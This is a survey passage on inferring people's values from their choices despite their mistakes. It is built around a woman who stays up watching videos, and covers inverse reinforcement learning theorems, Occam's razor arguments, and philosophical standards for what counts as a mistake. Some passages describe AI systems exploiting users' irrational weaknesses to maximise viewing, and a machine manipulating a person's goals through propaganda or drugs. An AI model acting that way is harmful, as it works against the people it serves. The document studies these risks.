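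In the bedtime case, a woman who never makes mistakes and values sleep at 2 and videos at 1 goes to bed on time every night. So does a woman who values sleep at 2 and videos at 1.9, and we can't tell them apart however many nights we observe. If both make random mistakes, with β at 5, the first watches videos on 0.7% of nights and the second on 38%. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems, perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while noisy-rational behaviour reveals all of it.

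These gains depend on the amount of error. Chan and colleagues tested eight flaws in small random environments and found that seven, at their most informative strength, could improve inference compared with perfect rationality. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

An observer with the wrong model fared much worse. Treating a biased person as noisy-rational could lead to poorer estimates than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Getting the type of bias right was often enough, even with the wrong strength, as in the bedtime example, where any positive value of k gives the right order. Observers who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than those who assumed random slips.

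All of this evidence comes from simulations. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers can't assign people a bias, and they have no independent record of a person's true reward function to check an inference against. Chan and colleagues also found a large difference between wrong models and perfect ones, which suggests that the gains in Shah and colleagues' earlier experiment were modest because its neural planner was weak.

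These studies treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The observer sees only the person's choices, and what it can learn from them depends on how the person learns.

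Suppose first that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning only that their average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then find the best option almost as quickly as the person does by predicting that the latest choice is the favourite, but it can't reliably learn anything more. Someone who loves thrillers and gets nothing from other films might pick a thriller every night, but so might someone who likes all genres equally. Both are no-regret learners, so the observer can't tell from their choices which preferences they have.

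The observer can do better when the person chooses noisily and their estimates of each option converge on the truth. It applies the inverse of the noisy-rational formula to the share of choices that went to each option. With β at 1 and shares of 60% for thrillers, 30% for comedies and 10% for documentaries, thrillers are worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10) ≈ 1.10 more than documentaries. Early experiments distort the shares, but their influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error falls towards zero if the person learns fast enough, although the guarantee is weak for options the person rarely chooses. They have not yet proved a guarantee for a measure of success between finding the favourite and recovering all the rewards.

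The positive result applies to ignorance that experience corrects, but the woman with the phone already knows what sleep is worth and still underweights it every night. An observer who applied the same method to her 73% would again conclude that the videos are worth 0.2 more than sleep.

### How much a wrong model costs

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters in practice whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model assigns exactly the right probabilities to the person's choices and grows as its probabilities get further from the right ones.

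The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model, set of observations and margin of error, there could be a person who differs from the model by less than that margin but whose reward function is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs such a person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that the observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to occur in practice.

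The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. In rough terms, as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead them to choose vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence between person and model

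The divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the reward. If the bound holds and c is not too small, improving the model of the person is worthwhile because it lowers the maximum error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, though they give a simple navigation example that violates it. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with both simulated biases and data from real players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

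This result does not help the observer in the bedtime example, whose model is far from correct. Given the woman's true values, the noisy-rational model predicts that she watches videos on 0.7% of nights, but she watches them on 73%. The constant c can also be very small when behaviour hardly depends on some part of the reward, as with the driver who planned seven steps ahead. The bound then allows a large error in that part even when the model is nearly right. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the model were correct.

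Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. They call a model robust to a certain kind of error if an observer with unlimited data always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one, whatever the person values. Equivalent can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that a model is robust exactly when the real person behaves as the model predicts someone with an equivalent reward function would.

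They also show that only three kinds of change to a reward function, alone or combined, leave the ranking of policies intact. The first multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The third, *potential shaping*, adds a bonus when the agent reaches a state and subtracts it, suitably discounted, when the agent leaves.

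The theorem distinguishes two mistakes the observer can make in the bedtime example. If it assumes a β of 5 when the true figure is 2.5, it infers rewards half as large as the real ones but keeps their order. If it leaves out the multiplier, it can get the order wrong, because someone who values sleep at 2 and videos at 1 then behaves like a noisy-rational person who prefers videos. Any multiplier below 1 reverses the order for some people. A multiplier of 0.9, for instance, reverses it for a person who values sleep at 1.05 and videos at 1.

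The person loses only 0.05 from that reversal, but under the 2022 standard it is a failure like any other. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) looked at the size of the errors and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. This is more pessimistic than the result of Hong and colleagues, but the two are compatible because Hong and colleagues bound the error only for people who satisfy their condition. Anyone who relies on that bound needs a reason to think that a particular person satisfies the condition.

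*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives another kind of guarantee, for people who are only slightly mistaken. Its method lets the observer choose the conditions under which an expert demonstrates a task. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. The method first tries all the available conditions in turn, then selects whichever is expected to give the most new information about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

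The main analysis assumes that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of random noise. Villin and colleagues report that their guarantees also hold for an expert who departs from this assumption, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. That error may be tolerable for a skilled operator with an occasional bad habit. In the bedtime case, the woman gets an average of 1.27 points a night when she could get 2, and recording more nights does not reduce her shortfall. Varying the conditions can still help, as the day-ahead choices did, because she makes her mistake in one setting and not in the other. But the observer must know or find out which setting that is.

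### Using the model against the person

A good model of someone's errors also makes it possible to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Five features of each video relate to what users enjoy, such as genre and story, and five to tricks that keep people watching, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has five tastes and five weaknesses to match:

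P(user watches to the end) = exp(−(distance from tastes)² − (distance from weaknesses)²)

Users benefit only from how well a video matches their tastes. A poor match leaves them worse off than if they had spent the time as they otherwise would have.

A system that knew users' tastes and weaknesses, and aimed to get them to watch its videos to the end, succeeded about 77% of the time. But users lost an average of 2.4 points, so they would have been better off without it. Another system always picked the video that best matched the user's tastes. Users finished only about 46% of its videos, but gained an average of about 3 points.

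Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems that began with partial knowledge and learned the rest from what people watched. A system that began by knowing users' tastes did the least harm at first but became more harmful as it discovered their weaknesses, while one that began by knowing their weaknesses did the most harm at first and improved as it learned their tastes. The results for both systems moved towards the same −2.4.

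Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that learning values directly would be better than learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. The simulation supports the warning about irrationalities for systems that maximise viewing. It doesn't show that knowledge of weaknesses is harmful in itself, since the gap between −2.4 and 3 comes from the two systems' different goals. The paper also doesn't offer a complete way to learn values directly. Gorman and Armstrong say that inferring values from behaviour requires extra assumptions about what people want, and that listing them all by hand would be prohibitively complex.

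The multiplier of 0.4 would be just as useful to software designed to keep the woman watching as to software designed to help her get what she values. The latter can ask her a day ahead, when she chooses sleep 88% of the time, while the former can wait until eleven, when any video worth more than 0.8 to her will probably win against a night's sleep worth 2.

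## Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

The methods for inferring values from choices all relied on assumptions about how people err, such as treating the woman's discounting of delayed benefits as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such assumptions are necessary no matter how much data an observer has on a person's behaviour.

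### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer everything that watching a person could ever reveal. It knows how the world works and it knows the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Two things remain hidden. One is her reward function R. The other is her *planner* p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and so contains all her reasoning, impatience and false beliefs. A planner-reward pair is *compatible* with her behaviour if

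p(R) = π

The observer has to pick the right planner and reward function from all the pairs compatible with the observed policy, and every reward function belongs to at least one such pair. For any reward function R and policy π, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π. For example, the woman might care only about how cold her bedroom is, but have a planner so defective that she spends her evenings on the phone anyway. Her behaviour also rules out few planners, because any planner that returns π for at least one reward function belongs to a compatible pair.

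Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. They see the result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. It also shows up in Bayes' rule, where P(behaviour | R) is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The observer can't compute this sum without P(p), a prior over the ways a person might plan. Data won't correct a bad prior over compatible pairs, because those pairs all predict the same behaviour. If one pair starts out ten times as probable as another, it stays ten times as probable. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, compares this to two physical theories with identical predictions. In physics, their relative probability makes no practical difference, since either theory will do for prediction. But a machine will treat a person differently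 depending on which account of her values it acts on.

### What a machine could lose

How badly could a machine do if it had to act without knowing R? Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, answered this for a machine that sees rewards distorted in some unknown way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the answer to people by treating human behaviour as a distorted version of the best behaviour. A policy's *regret* is how much less it earns, by the true reward function, than the best policy would. If any distortion is possible, then

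worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × the largest regret any policy could have

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reverse of R is 1 − R, and the machine acts for t steps. Let M be the most a policy can earn under R and m the least, and let R be the reward function with the widest gap between them. A policy that earns G under R earns t − G under the reverse, where the best possible total is t − m. Its regret is therefore M − G under R and G − m under the reverse. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

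Suppose software can switch the woman's phone off at eleven on any of the next ten nights. Under one hypothesis, a night's sleep is worth 1 and a night of videos 0, and under the other, these values are reversed. If the software switches the phone off every night, its regret is 10 if the second hypothesis is true. If it does so on five nights, its regret is 5 under either hypothesis, and no other schedule has a lower maximum regret.

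This is a worst case, and the bound does not indicate how likely it is. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because allowing every distortion removes any connection between what the machine observes and the truth. The cold-bedroom hypothesis has the same weakness. Few people would take it seriously, and preferring simple explanations to contrived ones is an obvious way to exclude it.

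### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists routinely rely on a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor fails for pairs of planners and rewards. They measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity* K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

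Suppose the woman makes no random slips. She always accepts when the phone offers at noon to lock the video app for the following night, and she always watches at eleven if the app is unlocked. All five pairs in the table produce this behaviour.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | How a machine would serve this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Gives delayed benefits 0.4 of their weight | Sleep 2, videos 1 | Help her get to bed |
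| Indifferent | Returns her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Do anything at all |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her behaviour as it is |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing what she was about to do |
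| Reversed sensible | Treats every reward as its negative, then plans like the sensible planner | Sleep −2, videos −1 | Keep her awake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. Under the greedy pair she never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair every choice she makes is a mistake.

Their proof compares each pair with the policy itself. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for her policy with one more short instruction, which feeds the reward function to the planner. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. In the other direction, a program for her policy becomes a degenerate pair with a few extra lines. The indifferent planner just returns the policy. The greedy planner is a loop that finds the largest number, and its reward function checks whether an action matches the policy. It follows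 that

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where c is a small constant. Turning the sensible pair into its reverse takes only two minus signs, so those two are also about equally complex.

A small difference in length can matter because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter than its reverse, it would be about a million times as probable. But adding two minus signs also turns the reversed pair back into the sensible one, so the argument gives no reason to think the sensible pair is shorter.

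Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which steps such as finding a maximum or changing a sign take little code. They prove only that the "reasonable" pair can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones, but they conjecture that it is considerably more complex, which would make it very improbable under a simplicity prior. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and they expect that anyone who could define this formally would already have solved most of the problem.

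There are several arguments for the conjecture. A sensible pair has to contain precise information about every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. People's judgements about such questions differ between cultures and individuals, and even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one.

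The argument from differences in judgement is the best of these. The policy already records what people would pay for chocolate, so the conjecture requires the sensible pair to contain information that the policy lacks. In the bedtime example, the pair does contain such information. The woman's day-ahead choices, even with her slips included, established only that the multiplier times the difference in value between sleep and videos is 0.4. An observer has to add information of its own to set the multiplier at 0.4 rather than 0.7.

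However, if people's heads contain something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may well run the planner on the reward function. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the degenerate pairs, and the conjecture would be false. Simplicity still wouldn't identify her values, because it wouldn't favour the sensible pair over the degenerate ones.

Another possibility is that people have no fixed reward function to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues from Occam's razor that we should prefer a theory in which people construct their preferences as they go, by completing patterns from memory, social context and their sense of who they are. The theory's proponents claim that it explains everything reward-based theories explain, with fewer assumptions. If they are right, the indifferent pair is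 the closest of the five to the truth, because it predicts what the woman does without attributing any values to her.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't help much. Counting running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, which must run the policy once for every possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a slightly modified version avoids the extra running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has nearly all its complexity in one of the two. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but not pairs that use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

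### Other kinds of ambiguity

Researchers knew long before this that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function, but the ambiguities they knew about are less serious. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes two. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only how the rewards are written down, since multiplying them all by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each never changes the best behaviour. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because one environment may not let the person show what she prefers. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments can eliminate experimental ambiguity with a fairly small number of experiments, if the person always acts optimally.

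*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for people who choose with a certain kind of randomness. Observing them under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover their reward function up to a constant.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions are consistent with various kinds of data. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all of those functions lead to the same result. For most kinds of data, they do when a machine only needs the best policy for the environment it learned in.

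A reward function learned from choices can fail as soon as the environment changes. Suppose that when the woman starts another video at eleven, half the time she is asleep by midnight and half the time she is still up at one. Her choices may reveal that starting the video has an average reward of 0.5, but not how the reward divides between the two outcomes. The early night could be worth 1 and the late one 0, or the early night −99 and the late one 100. Both divisions average 0.5, so she should make the same choice at eleven under either. But if the app begins to close itself at midnight, starting a video always leads to the early night, and its value is either 1 or −99. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the new environment behaves differently from the old, the learned reward function may be practically unconstrained.

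All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these results from Armstrong and Mindermann's case, where a machine learns the reward function and the planner together from a single stream of behaviour. Observing the person in more environments can't help in that case, because the person's policy already specifies what they would do in all of them.

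### Detecting a bias by intervening

An observer might also learn more by interfering than by watching. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study whether a machine can detect a user's bias from her choices. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options of unknown quality, such as series to watch. She learns correctly from experience, but has a distorted view of what she experienced.

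In the simplest version, she perceives a good evening as good with probability u and a bad evening as good with probability v. If a series provides a good evening a fraction μ of the time, it will seem good to her a fraction

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

of the time. With u at 1 and v at 0.5, a series that is good on 40% of evenings seems good on 70%. Biechy and colleagues prove that she then makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as an unbiased user whose series really is good on 70% of evenings. In simulations, programs trained to tell the two users apart from their choices did no better than chance. An observer who also knew how the evenings had actually gone could tell them apart.

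Confirmation bias, by contrast, makes a user more likely to discount a bad evening the more highly she already thinks of the series, so she can get stuck with a poor one. In one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices. The observer can test for the bias by making the same option fail repeatedly, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user is confident enough to begin with, a finite number of failures separates the two types to any desired accuracy. In simulations, the two types differed almost completely in their next choice after 16 rounds, or after 27 if the observer intervened only when the user picked the option herself and never forced a choice.

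The test doesn't work for every bias. If v is 0 in the simple version, the user perceives every forced failure as a failure, just as an unbiased user would. Whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias is also still an open question. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

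Armstrong and Mindermann's result would still hold even if a test of this kind were perfect. Their observer knows the woman's policy from the start, including how she would respond to a run of bad evenings. The test works because the observer chooses between two models of the user and has decided in advance that one is biased. But a user who sticks with a disappointing series may do so because she loves it, rather than because she is distorting the evidence.

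### Speech, brains and other people

Real observers can also listen to what people say. But telling a friend "I wish I'd gone to bed" is something the woman does, so it is part of her policy, and the indifferent planner reproduces it too. Her words reveal her values only if the observer assumes that what people say about their values is usually true. Most of us make this mild assumption, but her behaviour can't establish it. An observer who listens to her therefore still needs an assumption, about how far to believe her instead of how she plans.

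Another objection is that complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible pair is as short as a single digit in some languages. A language built around human concepts might also favour it, in a less obvious way. But anyone who chose a language for this reason would be using it to supply the human judgements about rationality that are missing from the behaviour.

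*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone is not enough to infer rewards. Its method, like one of Shah and colleagues', learns from cases where the rewards are known, but someone still has to decide what the rewards are in those cases.

A stronger objection is that we could also use knowledge of how the mind works. The theorems cover only what a person does, and two people can do the same thing for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in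 this hand. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

This kind of information can rule out pairs that are consistent with behaviour, so it weakens the conclusion for an observer who can get it. But it works for Alice only if the labels in her algorithm mean what they appear to mean, and brains have no such labels.

Even a complete and correctly labelled algorithm may not be enough to show what an agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. This is its whole algorithm, and it fits at least three accounts of what the agent wants. For the woman with the phone, eleven o'clock acts as the switch. The late hour may override what she really wants,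 much as coercive brain surgery would. It may free her from a plan she made out of duty. Or what she enjoys may change in the evening. We could learn from a full map of her brain how her behaviour changes and still not know which description to use.

Yet people interpret one another fairly well. A friend who heard about the late nights would never consider the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result also applies to humans, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

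This explanation seems reasonable, and it makes the practical outlook better than the theorems suggest. If people already share such assumptions, designers can try to pass them on to machines, using people's considered judgements or what they write about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data. But people agree mainly in rejecting absurd interpretations. They often disagree about whether a particular late night was a lapse, and even when they agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

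A machine could also go wrong even if it treated the absurd interpretations as unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can change what a person pursues, for example through propaganda or drugs. One interpretation is that the machine has overridden her values. Another is that she is still perfectly rational and now wants something else. Even if the machine gives the second interpretation a low probability, manipulating her can have the higher expected reward, provided that the new goal is very easy to satisfy and the manipulation does little harm by the standard of her old values.

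### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on worst cases or measures of complexity. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer with unlimited computing power has a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open, and still very hard when the person makes simple decisions in a toy world.

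A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate her, even though a more accurate model is a better one in most of machine learning. Acting on the woman's behalf, the machine would lock the video app at noon and start a video at eleven on any night when the app was unlocked. To do better than she does, it has to copy only some of her behaviour, which requires a model of her mistakes. It can't choose that model by accuracy, because models that treat different choices as mistakes can predict her equally well.

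*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that researchers intended language models to have with those inferred from the models' choices. Fitting preferences and decision errors together generally predicted new choices better than keeping the intended preferences and fitting only the errors. An observer who went by accuracy would therefore attribute unintended preferences to the models. This might be correct, but the models may also have made kinds of errors that the researchers did not account for, which would then appear as preferences. Better prediction alone does not show which explanation is right.

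Christiano's argument matters most where we want machines to outperform people. He accepts that in narrow tasks, such as driving, people are close enough to rational that a simple model of error will do, but he doubts that such a model will work for designing a city or running a company. He also doesn't expect it to help to ask what the brain is optimising, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what we want to know. Progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

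## What makes a choice a mistake

Behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes, so a machine that corrects people needs a standard from another source. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several standards, which can lead to different verdicts even in ordinary cases.

The woman with the phone is one such case. At noon she prefers sleep to videos for that night, but at eleven she chooses videos. She also believes that sleeping in on Saturday makes up for the week's short nights. Suppose that for her it doesn't, and she is slow and forgetful until Tuesday. Is she making a mistake when she watches videos at eleven?

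### Asking her

The simplest procedure is to ask the woman what she thinks of her own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the standard terms for this idea in 1971, and Sider summarises them in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a *second-order volition* is a desire to act on a particular first-order desire. If the woman wants to act on her desire for sleep at eleven but acts on a different desire instead, she has made a mistake by her own standard.

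*Learning (meta-)preferences* applies a similar idea to value learning. The machine starts from the preferences a person's choices reveal and corrects them for bias, but it counts something as a bias only if the person would, at some level, call it one. She might reject an influence on her choices, such as prejudice or worry, or want her decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency over time. Where two levels conflict, the higher one wins. This can protect behaviour that looks irrational. For example, most people would want their choice between two desserts not to depend on what else is on offer. A guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy breaks that rule, but on reflection would be happy to keep doing so.

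It isn't obvious why the higher-level desire should take priority. The woman may want her desire for sleep to prevail and also wish that she were less strict with herself, and we could then ask what she thinks of that wish. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can end this series of higher-level desires by committing herself decisively to one desire. He also described the *wanton*, who doesn't care which desires move her to act. By this standard a wanton never makes a mistake, even when her choices turn out badly.

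A person's verdict on a choice also depends on when and how someone asks for it. When someone asks the woman at breakfast whether she wishes she had gone to bed, she says yes. When someone asks her on Saturday afternoon what she would miss if the phone locked the app every night, she says that the hour after eleven is the only time nobody wants anything from her, and that she wouldn't give it up. She is calm and sincere both times. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, in ways that vary with the context. If so, she may have formed a new preference each time she was asked, rather than reporting one she already had.

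A machine could even influence the verdict by choosing which questions to ask, as *Learning (meta-)preferences* acknowledges. The essay suggests relying on evidence that the machine can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, and staying close to the higher-order preferences that people feel most strongly about. A cautious machine might ask the question several times, in different wordings, and correct only what the person rejects every time. That would protect this woman from a leading question, but it would also leave her evenings unchanged.

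### What she would want if she knew more

One of her beliefs is false, so her answers might change if she learned the truth. On *full-information accounts*, a choice is a mistake if the person would not want it once she knew all the relevant facts. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by having the person consider those facts vividly and repeatedly, then checking whether she still has it. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed asking a fully informed version of the person what she would want her actual self to want. The two selves can need different things, so the informed woman, knowing what happens at eleven, might want the actual woman to have a lock even if she had no use for one herself.

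If the phone showed her a record of her slow Mondays and she stopped watching, we could say that her late nights came from a false belief about Saturdays. But she might carry on. At noon she chose sleep even though she believed in the lie-in, so ignorance can't fully explain why she keeps watching at eleven. A person who knows all the facts can still give tomorrow's benefits only 0.4 of their weight. Railton also requires the informed self to reason correctly about how to achieve her ends, but impatience is not obviously an error of that kind.

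David Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 doubted that any single viewpoint could be informed enough to compare all the lives a person might lead. To compare two lives, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. But a sheltered life feels the way it does partly because the person living it doesn't know the alternatives, and someone who knows them can't experience that. If she lived the lives one after another, her memories of each would change how she experienced the next, and if she forgot each life before starting another, she would never know them all at once. Rosati also argued that someone who knew so much might be so different from the actual person that it is unclear why her opinion should count.

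A defender can reply that few decisions require anyone to compare all possible lives. The woman has spent many evenings both ways, and the fact she lacks is short enough to show on one screen. The reply is weaker for decisions that change the person making them, such as whether to have a child. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a machine could aim at informed preferences when people change their minds because they have learned or thought more. But when preferences drift, or a person deliberately takes up a new way of life, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

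### Extrapolating everyone

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a procedure that goes beyond missing facts and beyond a single person. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was looking for an initial goal for an AI far more capable than people. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their *volition*. To work it out, the AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want after four changes:

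- They know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes.
- They think faster or better. The woman might realise that she could have her quiet hour at nine if she moved a chore to the morning.
- They are more the people they wish they were. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.
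- They have grown up farther together, since people's views develop through contact and argument with others.

The AI would also check which of their desires people want it to take into account in the first place.

Yudkowsky names three things that make the result less trustworthy. *Spread* is unpredictability in what the person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. The woman's volition is muddled if she resents the lock on nights it is on and regrets the videos on nights it is off. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would accept a quiet hour at nine as soon as she heard the idea, so its distance is short.

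When people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI considers how strong and clear each preference is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't give us more cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where no agreement emerges, the AI leaves options open. If the whole result is too chaotic, it stops or calls a programmer.

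Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want the AI to prevent their deaths, but people would disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave toppings alone. Bedtimes are presumably more like toppings, so the full procedure would give no verdict on the woman's evening, though an extrapolation of her volition alone might.

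Yudkowsky had serious reservations about his own proposal. He called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the starting procedure, because they could prevent people from replacing that procedure with something better. He thought 80% of people might remain selfish even after extrapolation and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to add a list of rights to rule this out, because he thought that if he wrote down ten, he "would get at least three Wrong". Instead he considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. He also worried that detailed models of people might be conscious.

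He also opposed this kind of extrapolation between friends, because people do it unreliably and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. The same rule seems right for software on a phone, which could suggest the quiet hour at nine but shouldn't act on a conclusion that the woman has heard and rejected.

The procedure's own terms also depend on values. Someone has to decide, for example, how an AI should reduce Fred's hatred and which arguments he should hear first. Arbital concedes that even "know more" seems value-laden, and considers the proposal far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. Yudkowsky replies that the starting procedure only has to work well enough to determine which procedure people would prefer, which can then replace it. He accepts that different starting points might lead to different final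 procedures, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. This requires a starting procedure good enough to detect its own faults, and the essay doesn't explain how to build one.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a further problem, which Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested settling moral disagreements by bargaining, and in his original version each party had a random chance of becoming dictator if the talks failed. Let the best world be worth 1 to most people, the worst −100 and nothing at all 0. If 1% of people truly want the worst world for everyone else, a breakdown in talks is worth at most

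0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to the others. They would do better to hand over every resource in exchange for being left unharmed, which is worth 0. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out bargaining from a random dictator, and added that coherent extrapolated volition was probably not a good thing for unaided humans to try to implement anyway.

### Choices that hold in every condition

Welfare economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, which is difficult if preferences change with the time of day. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule in 2009 that avoids asking what anyone would want under ideal conditions. It separates the options from the conditions of choice, such as the hour or the order of a menu, which should not affect how good an option is:

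x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions

In the bedtime case, the rule ranks neither sleep nor videos above the other, because she chooses sleep at noon and videos at eleven. If she never watches until three when she could stop at one, the rule still ranks stopping at one as better. Random slips make the rule less useful, because a single slip is enough to remove a ranking.
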